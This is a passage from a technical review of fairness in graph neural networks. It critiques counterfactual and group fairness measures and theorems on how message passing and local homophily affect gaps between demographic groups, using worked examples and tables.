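On the synthetic graph, FairGNN had the smallest ΔSP of these models but by far the largest δ_CF, since about two thirds of its predictions changed when the attributes changed. GEAR brought δ_CF close to zero on all three datasets, but its ΔSP on the synthetic graph and Credit was about the same as the plain GCN's.

Ma and colleagues also removed parts of GEAR to see what each contributed. On Bail, δ_CF rose from 0.003 to 0.014 when training left out counterfactuals that change a person's own attribute, and to 0.022 when it left out those that change her neighbours' attributes, which supports treating neighbours' attributes as causes. Replacing the generator with plain flips raised δ_CF only to 0.007. Training without any counterfactuals gave a δ_CF of 0.027, still far below the GCN's 0.132 and GraphSAGE's 0.088.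 Much of GEAR's advantage must therefore come from something other than the counterfactuals, perhaps from limiting each prediction to a small subgraph.

Another of their measures, R², does not require a causal model. It is the share of the variation in predictions explained by the average attribute of a node and its neighbours. On Bail, R² was 0.075 for the GCN, 0.038 for GEAR and 0.025 for the GCN with NIFTY, so the model with the lowest δ_CF did not have the lowest R².

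### Eight nodes under four causal assumptions

In the eight-node example where each group is fully connected internally, ΔSP is 1. The model averages one feature and does not take group as an input, so flipping a node's group while keeping the edges fixed does not change the predictions. The unfairness score of Agarwal and colleagues is therefore 0.

Now suppose edges follow the attribute, so that a node that changes groups loses its old connections and connects to everyone in the other group. A4, with a feature of 0.2, moves from a group that averages 0.6 to one that averages (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2)/5 = 0.42 with A4 included. Its prediction changes from 1 to 0.

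We can also change a node's feature when its group changes, using Ma and colleagues' rule of shifting it by the difference between the group averages, here 0.125. The table shows the effect of changing one node's group at a time.

| What the attribute influences | Nodes whose own prediction changes |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | none |
| The feature | 4 of 8 (all of B) |
| The edges | 5 of 8 (A4 and all of B) |
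| The feature and the edges | 7 of 8 (all except A1) |

The model and the data are the same in every row. Only the assumption about what group membership causes is different.

These counts leave out effects on other people. If A1 joins group B and only the edges change as a result, A1's prediction stays at 1. But A1's feature of 0.9 raises B's average from 0.475 to 0.56, which changes the predictions for all four original members of B from 0 to 1.

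δ_CF also depends on the choice of s′ and s″. If all eight nodes switch groups at once and only the edges change as a result, the same nodes remain connected and no prediction changes. If all eight belong to group A, or all eight to group B, all the nodes are connected and every prediction is 1, so four predictions differ from the real ones. Comparing all-A with all-B therefore gives a δ_CF of 0, while comparing either with the real groups gives 0.5.

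### Looking for a real counterpart

Several researchers object that both flipped and generated counterfactuals are unrealistic. *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes a loan applicant whose race changes while income and postcode stay the same, although both often correlate with race. *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that GEAR's generator is trained without real counterfactuals, so training does not correct it when it produces implausible people.

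Whether this is a flaw depends on what the measure is used for. Auditors sometimes send employers identical CVs under different names to test whether the name itself affects the decision, and for that purpose it does not matter that such pairs of applicants are rare in reality. Flipping the sensitive attribute similarly tests whether the attribute itself affects a model's prediction. The objection is stronger when someone takes a low score as evidence that the model is fair in a broader sense.

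Guo and colleagues' method, CAF, looks for counterfactuals among the real nodes instead. If a college rejected a female applicant, CAF looks for a male applicant with a similar background. For node i, it finds the node j that minimises the distance between their representations h:

$$\min_j \|h_i - h_j\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_j = y_i,\; s_j \neq s_i$$

CAF matches each node with its ten nearest counterparts, which are nodes with the same label y but a different sensitive attribute s. It uses predicted labels for nodes whose true label is unknown. It splits each node's representation into a content half, which should determine the label, and an environment half, which should contain whatever depends on the sensitive attribute. Training makes the content half of each node similar to those of its counterparts.

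The obvious counterpart for A4 is B4, which has the same feature and true label but gets the opposite prediction. However, CAF searches for counterparts by representation, and the averaging model gives every node in B the same value. B3 therefore matches A4 as closely as B4 does, so a model that blurs the differences between people also makes its counterparts less precise.

Guo and colleagues measured δ_CF only on a synthetic graph of 2,000 nodes, where they could regenerate the data with every attribute flipped and all random noise unchanged. GraphSAGE scored 11.76% and CAF 7.12%, but CAF scored 13.47%, worse than GraphSAGE, when trained from scratch instead of from a pre-trained model. CAF's counterparts on this graph were closer to the true counterfactuals than those of NIFTY and GEAR. On real data, the paper reported only group measures. CAF lowered GraphSAGE's ΔSP on the German dataset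 from 23.79 to 6.60 and its ΔEO from 15.13 to 1.58, which improves group fairness, but these metrics do not measure counterfactual fairness.

Requiring labels to match can hide unfairness when discrimination has affected the labels. In Kusner and colleagues' example of a prejudiced employer, a woman may default on a loan because she was refused a job. CAF would match her with a man who defaulted for another reason. A model that treats them alike would look fair, although she would probably have repaid had she been a man.

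Good counterparts may also be scarce. In the Sport dataset, the 1,627 white baseball players would need counterparts among 118 black baseball players. If each white player had ten matches, the average black player would serve as a counterpart about 138 times.

In *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*, Wo, Liu and colleagues (2024) used Pokec-n, a social network grouped by region. They replaced each person's same-region contacts with similar people from the other region, where they could find any. The average person has 16.5 contacts, and the number from the other region rose from 0.7 to 8.1. This suggests that they found no suitable replacement for about half of the same-region contacts.

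Wang, Gu and colleagues search for counterparts when the sensitive attribute is unknown. Their method learns a few summary numbers from the other features and the edges, and treats each as a sensitive attribute. Such a number may represent race, but it may equally represent something harmless.

Using real counterparts avoids inventing people, but B4 is still a different person from A4, and the data covers only part of B4's life. Comparing them is closer to individual fairness, restricted to pairs from different groups, than to the causal definition of counterfactual fairness.

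In *Finding Counterfactual Evidences for Node Classification*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for pairs of nodes with similar features and similar neighbourhoods to which the model gives different labels. They ignore the sensitive attribute during the search. To compare neighbourhoods, they blend each node's features with those of its neighbours, much as a GNN does but without learned weights. In the German credit dataset, they found two clients with similar records and connections, one of whom the model approved and the other it refused.

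Qiu and colleagues then used the pairs to measure how much a feature such as race matters. For each white defendant in the Bail dataset, they took the ten most similar defendants with the opposite prediction and computed the share who were not white. The average share was 0.55 for a GCN, the highest of any feature, and 0.48 for FairGNN, where race ranked sixth. They conclude that FairGNN depends less on race.

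The evidence is modest, since the share fell by only 0.07 and race dropped in the ranking partly because other features scored higher than before. The score also lacks a baseline. If half of all defendants are white, half of the randomly chosen counterparts of a white defendant would not be white, so the score would be 0.5 even for a model that ignores race.

### Checking the measures against a known truth

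Nobody knows the true counterfactuals for real people, so researchers can test a measure only on data they have generated. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph Data*, added an artificial network and artificial causal effects to the Credit data, in two versions called D1 and D2. They estimate the rate of positive predictions if everyone belonged to one group, minus the rate if everyone belonged to the other. A person's features change with her own attribute and her neighbours', but the edges stay fixed. The table gives the scores of a plain GCN.

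| Dataset | ΔSP | Causal score that ignores the network | Dai and colleagues' estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.058 | 0.032 | 0.179 | 0.196 |
| D2 | 0.083 | 0.046 | 0.672 | 0.688 |

On D2, a causal measure that treats people as independent captured only a fifteenth of the true effect. Penalizing this measure when training a GCN lowered it to 0.007 on D2, but the true effect was 0.698, slightly larger than without the penalty. On D1, a GCN trained with a penalty on ΔSP reached a ΔSP of 0.007, but the true effect more than doubled to 0.422.

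Dai and colleagues prove that one can estimate the effect from observational data under two conditions. First, the neighbours' influence must pass through a message-passing step, whose result then combines with the person's own unobserved traits. Second, those traits must be independent of their position in the network. If ambitious people have both more contacts and higher incomes, the second condition fails, and one generally cannot estimate the effect, even with unlimited data.

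The proof also requires that every kind of network position sometimes occurs with neighbours who all belong to one group. In a network where women and men mix evenly, the chance that a person with ten contacts has only women as contacts is about one in a thousand. The estimate for people with ten contacts would therefore have to be extrapolated from very few such cases, or from none.

The close match between estimate and truth is encouraging but limited evidence, because Dai and colleagues generated the data with the same kind of causal model that their method assumes. They also report that GEAR's fairness score, δ_CF, differed greatly from the true effect on D2. This counts less against GEAR than it seems to, because δ_CF is the share of predictions that change, while the true effect is a difference in rates. If half the predictions change from 0 to 1 and the other half from 1 to 0, δ_CF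 is 1 and the difference in rates is 0.

### The causal diagram decides the result

Valério and colleagues tested how much an audit depends on the assumed causal diagram, using tabular data rather than networks. They simulated 1,000 people with a binary attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂, and trained classifiers on the features alone. They then used an algorithm to search for causal diagrams that fit 100 resampled versions of the data, and repeated the audit with every diagram it found. The table shows the share of a logistic regression's negative predictions that became positive when A changed from 0 to 1.

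| Restriction on the causal diagrams | Average share that changed | 95% range over the diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.205 | 0 to 0.600 |
| X₁ and X₂ cannot influence A | 0.579 | 0.500 to 0.667 |
| A cannot influence X₁ | 0.004 | 0 to 0.067 |
| A cannot influence X₂ | 0.184 | 0 to 0.592 |

The same classifier discriminates heavily if we believe that A affects X₁, and is nearly fair if we believe that it does not. The results of the audit of the Adult dataset, which has 48,842 census records, also depended on the assumptions. Without restrictions, the audit suggested that the classifiers did not discriminate by gender, but with high uncertainty. When Valério and colleagues assumed that nothing else in the data could affect age, native country, race or sex, which is hard to dispute, the audit showed unfairness to women with high confidence.

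Graph researchers also disagree about the causal diagram. Ma and colleagues assume that the attribute influences the features, the edges and the true labels, while Guo and colleagues assume that it influences the features and edges but not the labels. Both used the Bail and Credit datasets. A model that predicts every label correctly is generally unfair under the first diagram, as in the world with the prejudiced employer, but perfectly fair under the second.

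Liu, Chen and colleagues use a third diagram in *Learning Fair Graph Representations via Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency* (AAAI 2026), in which the attribute affects the outcome through the features, the edges and a direct link to the learned representation. They acknowledge that counterfactual probabilities are often impossible to compute without the true causal model, so they assume that nothing unobserved influences both the representation and the outcome, and that changing the representation pushes the outcome in only one direction.

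The most common way to address dependence on the causal diagram is to try several diagrams. Ma and colleagues fitted different causal models to their real data and report that the results were broadly consistent, though they show results for only one. Valério and colleagues go further by reporting a range instead of a single score, and the width of the range shows how much the conclusion depends on the diagram. Their search algorithm assumes that people are independent, so it would need changes to work on a network.

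An auditor who already has a few plausible diagrams can skip the search, compute the score under each diagram, and publish all the results. For the eight nodes, she would report that between zero and seven of the predictions depend on the group.

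## How averaging over neighbours changes the gap between groups

In the eight-node example, connecting each group internally raised ΔSP from 0.25 to 1, and connecting everyone to everyone lowered it to 0. Two effects of averaging explain these results. Averaging pulls the groups' means together when people have contacts in the other group, which narrows the gap. It also reduces the variation within each group, so the groups overlap less and a threshold separates them more sharply. Which effect is stronger depends on how many contacts people have and how many of those are in their own group.

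### An illustration with two equal groups

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Two groups are equally large, and one feature is normally distributed in each, with the same standard deviation σ but different means, μ₀ and μ₁. Each node has d neighbours, a share ε of them in its own group. The model replaces each node's feature with the plain average of its neighbours' features, which are drawn independently from their groups' distributions.

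The expected average is εμ₀ + (1−ε)μ₁ for a node in the first group and (1−ε)μ₀ + εμ₁ for a node in the second. Subtracting one from the other gives (2ε−1)(μ₀−μ₁), so averaging multiplies the difference between the means by 2ε−1. The standard deviation of an average of d independent values is σ/√d. The separation, meaning the difference between the means in units of the standard deviation, therefore changes by the factor

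$$(2\varepsilon-1)\sqrt{d}$$

If the threshold lies midway between the means and the separation is z, then ΔSP = 2Φ(|z|/2) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the table, the initial separation is 0.5 and every node has 16 neighbours.

| Own-group share ε | Difference between means | Standard deviation | Separation | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
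| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.25 | −1.2 | 0.45 (groups swapped) |

Averaging more than doubles ΔSP if 80% of a person's contacts belong to their own group, and cuts it by more than half if 55% do. The break-even share for a person with d contacts is 0.5 + 0.5/√d, which is 0.75 for four contacts, 0.625 for 16 and 0.55 for 100. In a dense network, even mild homophily therefore widens the gap. Averaging can also widen the gap when most contacts are between groups, but it then puts the group that was behind ahead, which ΔSP does not show.

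For groups of unequal size, the chance-corrected sensitive homophily, (h − c)/(1 − c), replaces 2ε−1, and this is exact if everyone within a group has the same number of contacts. In the basketball network, 73% of links join players from the same side of the US–foreign divide, which would give 0.46 for groups of equal size. But US players hold most of the connections, so many of these links would arise by chance, and the corrected value is about 0.25.

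A second round of averaging repeats both effects. If a person's contacts have few other contacts in common, ΔSP rises from 0.45 to about 0.70 for ε = 0.8 and falls from 0.08 to 0.02 for ε = 0.55.

### How the assumptions affect the result

The least realistic assumption is that contacts' features are independent within each group. Friends resemble each other in more ways than their group, so averaging their features cancels less of the variation. Suppose the features of any two of a person's contacts have a correlation of 0.1 beyond what their groups explain. With 16 contacts and ε = 0.8, ΔSP rises to 0.30, compared with 0.45 under independence. However many contacts people have, the standard deviation of the average cannot fall below √0.1, or about a third, of its original value.

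The position of the threshold can even reverse the result. Suppose a lender fixes it half a standard deviation above the midpoint. With ε = 0.8 and 16 contacts, ΔSP falls from 0.17 to 0.08, because averaging puts nearly everyone below the threshold. A model that learns its own threshold would adjust it.

The illustration also gives every node the same share of neighbours from its own group. In real networks this share varies, and *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (2024) includes a theoretical analysis of how a node's local homophily can change predictions for the two groups.

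### The FMP condition

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022) derived a condition that combines both effects. Their paper, *FMP*, also presents fair message passing, a method for correcting these effects. They assume that features are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and that the graph is random, with one edge probability within groups and another across groups. The model averages once over each node and its neighbours, without learned weights.

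They measure bias by how much a node's representation reveals about its group, known as mutual information. This is hard to compute exactly here, so they use an upper bound. In the illustration, the bound is 0.06 before averaging, 0.30 after averaging with ε = 0.8 and 0.01 after averaging with ε = 0.55. For two groups of equal size, mutual information can be at most 0.69.

Jiang and colleagues prove that averaging increases this measure whenever

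$$(\nu_1-\nu_2)^2 \cdot \min(\zeta_1,\zeta_2) > 1$$

Here ν₁ is the weight that the average of a node in group 1 puts on group 1, including the node itself, and ν₂ is the weight that the average of a node in group 2 puts on group 1. Their difference is the factor by which the distance between the group means shrinks. ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the expected numbers of values in each group's averages, so they determine how much the variation shrinks. (The formulas in the paper's main text have errors in the indices. These definitions follow its proof.)

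With equal groups, the left-hand side is the square of (2ε−1)√d, once each node counts as one of its own neighbours. For 16 contacts, it is 6.6 if ε is 0.8 before the node itself is counted, and 0.40 if ε is 0.55. Averaging reduces the measure for equal groups whenever the left-hand side is below 1. For unequal groups, the measure can rise even if the condition fails.

Jiang and colleagues draw four conclusions, that averaging adds more bias if

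- sensitive homophily is high,
- the graph has more nodes,
- the graph is denser, meaning that a larger share of all possible edges exists,
- the groups are closer in size.

Size and density both matter because multiplying them gives the average number of contacts. If a social network doubles its membership while people keep 100 friends each, its density halves and the condition is practically unchanged, so a larger network is not riskier in itself.

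Group balance has an effect largely because raw homophily is held constant. In a graph of 10,000 nodes with ten neighbours each on average and a homophily of 0.8, the left-hand side is 4.5 for two equal groups but only 0.04 if one group has 90% of the nodes. With such unequal groups, random wiring produces a homophily of 0.82, so the 0.8 reflects no preference for one's own group.

Their simulations agree with these conclusions. They generated graphs of this size and density with two features, placed the group means 1.4 standard deviations apart, and measured how averaging changed ΔSP. The increase was generally larger with higher homophily, more nodes, more edges and more balanced groups. The pattern was similar when one feature varied more than the other. In their main setting with equal groups, the condition implies that averaging adds bias only if homophily exceeds about 0.62.

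### Theorems that follow one of the two effects

Several other papers prove that message passing increases bias, but each proof covers only the variation within groups or only the difference between them. *BeMap* (Lin, Kang and colleagues) defines bias as 1 divided by the average squared distance between nodes and the centre of their group, measured on the part of each representation that carries information about the group. It proves that one round of message passing multiplies this average squared distance by the average of 1/d, where d is a node's number of neighbours, so bias rises 16-fold if every node has 16 neighbours.

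This is the shrinking variation from the illustration, but the proof holds the group centres fixed. Lin and colleagues justify this by noting that the weights in each average add up to 1, but the centres still move when people have contacts in the other group. When all eight nodes in the earlier example are connected to each other, every value becomes 0.54, so the distance to the centre is 0 and this measure of bias is infinite, although ΔSP is 0. The theorem also assumes a random graph in which every pair connects with the same probability regardless of group, and in such a graph the two centres nearly merge.

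Their experiment is better evidence. They trained a two-layer MLP and a two-layer GCN on Pokec-z, the Slovak social network, leaving out the sensitive attribute, region. They froze the first layer of each and trained a simple classifier to predict people's region from its output. With the MLP's output, the classifier predicted the majority region for everyone. With the GCN's output it was much more accurate, especially for people whose contacts were mostly from the minority region. The GCN had therefore picked up regional information from the edges, though the experiment does not show how much that information affects the final predictions.

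*FairSIN*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues, instead follows the difference between groups. The method adds the neighbours' average to a node's own features. Yang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this multiplies the expected difference between the linear scores for the right and the wrong group by 1 + (2ε−1), where ε is the probability that a neighbour belongs to the same group. The difference therefore grows when neighbours are more likely than not to share a group, by a factor of 1.6 for ε = 0.8. But doubling every feature would also double the difference without adding information about any node, so the theorem alone does not prove that the group is easier to guess. Yang and colleagues also trained new predictors on the features before and after adding the neighbours' average. The predictors assigned a higher probability to the true group afterwards, which is stronger evidence.

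If the average is added to a node's features instead of replacing them, the neighbours have less effect, whether they widen or narrow the gap between groups. In the illustration, adding the average gives a ΔSP of 0.30 for ε = 0.8 and 0.21 for ε = 0.55, whereas replacing the features gives 0.45 and 0.08.

### The random-walk bound in FairSample

Cong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *FairSample*, limit how far apart the two groups' average outputs can be after several rounds. They use a GCN without nonlinear steps, in which K rounds of averaging amount to a random walk of K steps. A node's representation is the average feature of the places where such walks end. Let β_in be the chance that a walk from a random member of a group ends inside that group, and β_out the chance that a walk from outside ends there. Their proof gives, for each group,

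$$\text{difference in average outputs} \le \|W\| \left(|\beta_{in}-\beta_{out}| \cdot \|\mu_0-\mu_1\| + 2\sqrt{m}\,\delta\right)$$

where ‖W‖ is the largest stretching factor of the learned weights, m is the number of features and δ is the largest deviation of any person's feature from the group mean. The bound separates three sources of unfairness, namely the weights, the features and the edges. For one step and equal groups, β_in − β_out is 2ε−1, and after K steps it is (2ε−1)^K. With ε = 0.8 it is 0.6 after one round and 0.36 after two.

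Without edges, every walk stays where it started and β_in − β_out is 1, its highest possible value. So if the weights stay the same, averaging cannot raise the bound. The bound applies to the score-based gap, not the thresholded one, so it is consistent with the illustration. There, averaging with ε = 0.8 shrank the gap between the group averages from 0.5 to 0.3 but raised ΔSP, the gap between the shares above the threshold, from 0.20 to 0.45.

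The bound is also loose. Suppose there is one feature, ‖W‖ is 1 and the most unusual person is three standard deviations from the group mean. With ε = 0.8 the bound is 0.3 + 6 = 6.3, while the actual difference in the illustration is 0.3. Mixing the groups perfectly would lower the bound only to 6. The second term, 6, covers cases where a person's features depend on her position in the network, which the illustration excludes.

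The same edges can increase the separation between groups for one attribute and reduce it for another. In Cong and colleagues' two Pokec networks, 95% and 96% of edges join people from the same region, but only 47% and 46% join people of the same gender. If each person had 16 contacts and the groups were equal in size, averaging over contacts would increase the separation between regions about 3.6-fold and shrink the separation between genders to about a quarter. A claim that message passing amplifies bias on Pokec is therefore incomplete without the attribute.

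### The link-prediction bound in FairWire

For predicted links, Kose and Shen (2024), in *FairWire*, bound the dyadic gap in average scores. Their analysis covers attributes with any number of values by comparing each group with everyone else. Two terms, α₁ and α₂, describe the edges:

- α₁ is the difference between how many contacts in group k an average member of k has and how many an average outsider has.
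- α₂ is the same difference for contacts outside group k.

Among the six borrowers, a woman has two female contacts on average and a man has 0.67, so α₁ for women is 1.33. A man has two male contacts on average and a woman has 0.67, so α₂ is also 1.33. Both terms would be 0 if four of the eight edges joined a woman and a man, two joined women and two joined men, which would make edges as common across groups as within them.

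With equal groups and d contacts per person, both terms equal (2ε−1)d. They are proportional to d rather than its square root because Kose and Shen model a GNN that adds up its neighbours' values instead of averaging them. The terms stay above 0 if one group has more contacts than the other, even if nobody prefers their own group. In a GCN, the degree weights would remove much of this effect.

The proof assumes that every node connects to its own group at least as densely as to others, which leaves out people with mostly cross-group contacts. The full bound on the difference between two groups' representations is also too loose to use as an estimate, because it contains a term 2√N·Δ, where N is the number of nodes and Δ is the furthest that any node's summed representation lies from the overall mean in any dimension. Because every node lies within Δ of the mean in each dimension, two group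 averages can never differ by more than 2√F·Δ, where F is the number of dimensions. For 10,000 nodes and 64 dimensions, this simple limit is 16Δ, whereas the extra term alone is 200Δ. (Both limits grow by the same factor if the layer's nonlinear step stretches differences.) The analysis is useful because it identifies which edge counts to balance, and Kose and Shen base a training penalty on α₁.

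### Learned weights and nonlinear layers

The FMP condition and the theorem in *BeMap* describe representations before a trained classifier uses them. Because training chooses weights that predict the label, a GNN may put little weight on a feature that reveals the group, or a lot if group membership helps predict the outcome. Cong and colleagues include the weights as a factor but treat them as fixed, although training on a different graph would produce different weights. The factor also depends on the scale of the model's outputs, as the InFoRM bias score does.

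Nonlinear steps can create a difference between groups that no linear analysis would predict. Suppose two groups have the same normal feature distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but members of one group have one neighbour each and members of the other have 16. After averaging over neighbours, both means are still 0, but the standard deviations are 1 and 0.25. Replacing negative numbers with zero then raises the means to 0.40 and 0.10. Cong and colleagues leave nonlinear GCNs to future work. Lin and colleagues defend their linear model by showing that it classifies the basketball players about as accurately as a nonlinear one, but similar accuracy does not imply similar gaps. Kose and Shen allow nonlinear steps, but account for them only through a limit on how much they can stretch differences.

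### Trained networks compared with the theory

Measurements on trained networks mostly agree with the theory about the direction in which the gap changes. In *Chasing Fairness in Graphs*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023) compared five GNNs with an MLP baseline on Pokec-z, Pokec-n and the basketball data. The GNN had a higher ΔSP than the MLP in 13 of the 15 comparisons, though many of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. The exceptions were JKNet on Pokec-z and GAT on the basketball data.

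The predicted size of the effect fits the measurements less well. On Pokec-n, ΔSP was 1.5 points for the MLP and 3.5 for the GCN. The average person there has about 16 contacts and the corrected sensitive homophily is about 0.88, so one round of averaging should multiply the separation by about 3.6 and raise ΔSP from 1.5 points to 5.5. In the basketball data, where players have at least 50 contacts, the same calculation raises the MLP's ΔSP from 22.4 points to at least 38, but the GCN's ΔSP was 23.7. Likely reasons for the mismatch include correlated features among contacts and learned weights.

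Higher accuracy could also explain part of a GNN's larger ΔSP, as it did for the athletes in the Sport dataset. It probably explains little on Pokec-n, where the GCN's accuracy was only 0.6 percentage points higher than the MLP's.

### Why ΔEO needs a separate analysis

None of these theorems covers ΔEO, which depends on how edges relate to labels as well as groups. Sensitive homophily alone is not enough to predict it, as the following example shows. Suppose 70% of group A and 30% of group B have a true label of 1. Everyone's feature is their label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0.5. The model then averages over 16 contacts, all from the person's own group.

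| Values averaged | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | ΔEO | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, own feature only | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 16 contacts with labels typical of the group | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 16 contacts with the person's own label | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.38 |

Sensitive homophily is 1 in both cases with contacts, but ΔEO differs. ΔEO is 0.53 when contacts' labels are only typical of the group, because a creditworthy member of group B gets a low score when most of her contacts have a label of 0. It is 0 when contacts share her label, because averaging then removes noise and helps both groups equally. ΔSP rises in both cases.

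In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the GNNs had a higher ΔEO than the MLP in only 10 of 15 cases. On the basketball data, the GCN's ΔSP was 1.3 points higher than the MLP's, but its ΔEO was 0.5 points lower.

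## Nodes whose neighbourhoods differ from the rest of the graph

In a real network, most people may have contacts who resemble them, while a few have contacts who mostly don't. A GNN learns mainly from the majority, and a single ΔSP for the whole graph can hide how the model treats people whose contacts differ from them.

Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out when ΔSP is computed over the whole graph. Suppose half of a lender's male customers and half of its female customers have contacts who mostly share their repayment record. Among these customers, the model approves 70% of the men and 50% of the women. Among the rest, it approves 40% of the men and 60% of the women. Both groups have an overall approval rate of 55%, so ΔSP is 0 even though each half has a gap of 20 points.

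A large gap can also have little effect on the overall gap when it affects few people. In Pokec-n, with users grouped by region, only 1.5% of users have at least 40% of their contacts in the other region. If both regions had the same share of such users, a difference of 50 percentage points between the regions' approval rates within that 1.5% would change the overall gap by less than one percentage point.

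Measuring unfairness only within parts of the graph can also mislead, so an audit needs to measure it across the whole graph as well. Suppose a model approves 70% of everyone in one kind of neighbourhood and 30% of everyone in another, so that neither kind has a gap between women and men. If 80% of the men live in the first kind and 80% of the women in the second, the model approves 62% of men and 38% of women overall. Only the graph-wide ΔSP of 24 points shows this difference.

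### Measuring gaps by local homophily

In *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods*, Loveland, Zhu and colleagues sorted nodes by the local label homophily and local sensitive homophily of their immediate neighbours. They divided each measure into ranges 0.2 wide, giving 25 neighbourhood types, and compared F1, ΔSP and ΔEO across them.

The first experiments used synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes and 10,000 edges, in which the two kinds of homophily could be set separately. They compared three GNNs designed for homophilous graphs, including the GCN, with four designed for heterophilous graphs, in which neighbours mostly differ. The heterophilous designs, which include GraphSAGE, keep a node's own information separate from its neighbours'. They had a higher F1 and smaller gaps in nearly every kind of neighbourhood, and their advantage was largest where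 at least 80% of a node's neighbours belonged to one group.

The homophilous designs did worst where the two kinds of homophily diverged, with ΔSP 18% worse and ΔEO 35% worse. For example, a woman might have repaid her loans, while her contacts are nearly all women and most of them defaulted. Averaging over her contacts strengthens the signal about her gender and weakens the signal about her repayment.

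Overall label homophily on Pokec-n is 0.75, but many users have a local label homophily far from that. Among users with a local sensitive homophily above 0.6, differences in fairness appeared where fewer than 40% of a user's contacts shared their label. Over the whole graph, the homophilous designs averaged a ΔSP of 6 points and the heterophilous ones 1 point.

Loveland, Zhu and colleagues could not draw firm conclusions from the basketball data because it has only 403 players. A quarter of them form the test set, and about 94 of those have a local sensitive homophily above 0.6. If these were spread evenly over five ranges of label homophily, each range would have about 19 players. Even with ten players from each group in a range, and a model that gave every player the same 50% chance of a positive prediction, the measured ΔSP would average about 18 points. Because ΔSP is an absolute value,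 chance differences in either direction count as positive gaps, so averaging over more small cells doesn't remove the error. Anyone who splits a test set this finely should report the number of nodes in each cell.

### A theorem about two test nodes

*Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, by Loveland and Koutra, studies what happens when test nodes have a different local homophily from the training nodes. Its theorem concerns a one-layer GNN that sums the features of a node and its d neighbours and applies learned weights. Each node has two features, one indicating its label with average strength μ_l and the other indicating its group with average strength μ_s.

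The training data is as biased as possible, with k of the n training nodes having label 0 and belonging to group 0, and all the others having label 1 and belonging to group 1. A share h of each node's neighbours have the same label and group as the node, and the rest differ from it in both.

The theorem then compares two test nodes, u and v. Both have label 0, but u belongs to group 0 and v to group 1. Both have a local homophily of h + α, so α is the shift from the training graph. The expected difference between their scores for the correct label, rearranged into three factors, is

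$$E[p_u]-E[p_v] = \frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{\mu_s^2}{\mu_l^2+\mu_s^2}\cdot\frac{1+d(2h+2\alpha-1)}{1+d(2h-1)}$$

The first factor is the share of training nodes with label 0. The second increases as the features indicate the group more strongly. Only the third depends on the shift.

Loveland and Koutra conclude that the gap increases with the size of the shift and that it is non-zero when α is not 0, but neither conclusion follows from the formula. The table gives the third factor for nodes with ten contacts and a training homophily of 0.8.

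| Shift α | Local homophily of u and v | Gap relative to its value without a shift |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 1.0 | 1.57 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| −0.35 | 0.45 | 0 |
| −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.71 |
| −0.8 | 0 | −1.29 |

The gap exists without any shift, shrinks to zero as local homophily falls to 0.45, and reverses below that. It exceeds its original size only when local homophily is above 0.8 or below 0.1.

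A misprint in the theorem does not explain the discrepancy, because the proof in the appendix arrives at the same third factor. (The printed constant does seem to be wrong. Multiplying out the appendix's own weights and features gives a gap twice as large, which leaves the ratios in the table unchanged.)

The gap at α = 0 arises because group and label always coincide in the training data, so training cannot separate their effects and the model relies on both features. Both features point to label 0 for u, but they point in opposite directions for v and cancel out if they are equally strong. A shift in local homophily then scales this difference up or down.

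The gap between u and v reverses because the model now misclassifies u. When most of a node's contacts differ from it, their features outweigh its own in the sum. An earlier theorem about accuracy, in *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks*, gives the same turning point. If training homophily is 0.8, a GNN of this type misclassifies a typical node with ten contacts once the node's local homophily drops below 0.45.

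That earlier work also derives a formula for a heterophilous design and concludes that such designs are generally less sensitive to the shift. The size of the effect depends on a coefficient. In this example, the coefficient is 1.43 for the homophilous design and 1.62 for the heterophilous one, so the heterophilous design is slightly more sensitive. In a graph with a homophily of 0.4, the coefficients are −10 and −4, so the heterophilous design is much less sensitive.

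Two of the fairness theorem's assumptions limit what it can explain. The first is that u and v have the same true label, so the gap between them is closer to ΔEO than to ΔSP, the metric Loveland and Koutra used in their experiments. The second is that a neighbour with the same label as a node always belongs to the same group, so the theorem does not apply to the neighbourhoods with diverging homophily that did worst in the synthetic experiments.

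### Three datasets and a split by neighbourhood

For their experiments, Loveland and Koutra built three datasets with a wide range of local label homophily.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Prediction | Groups | Label homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolokers-Fair | 11,758 workers on a crowdsourcing platform | 519,000 | banned or not | English or another main language | 0.58 |
| FB-Penn94-Fair | 7,016 students on Facebook | 59,845 | one of five majors | gender | 0.39 |
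| Pokec-Fair | 69,949 users of Pokec | 130,000 | one of five occupations | gender | 0.38 |

They call Tolokers-Fair homophilous and the other two heterophilous, based on the raw shares. But random wiring would give a homophily of 0.5 with two equally common classes and only 0.2 with five. If the classes were equally common in each dataset, correcting for chance would give 0.16 for Tolokers-Fair, 0.24 for FB-Penn94-Fair and 0.23 for Pokec-Fair, making Tolokers-Fair the least homophilous of the three.

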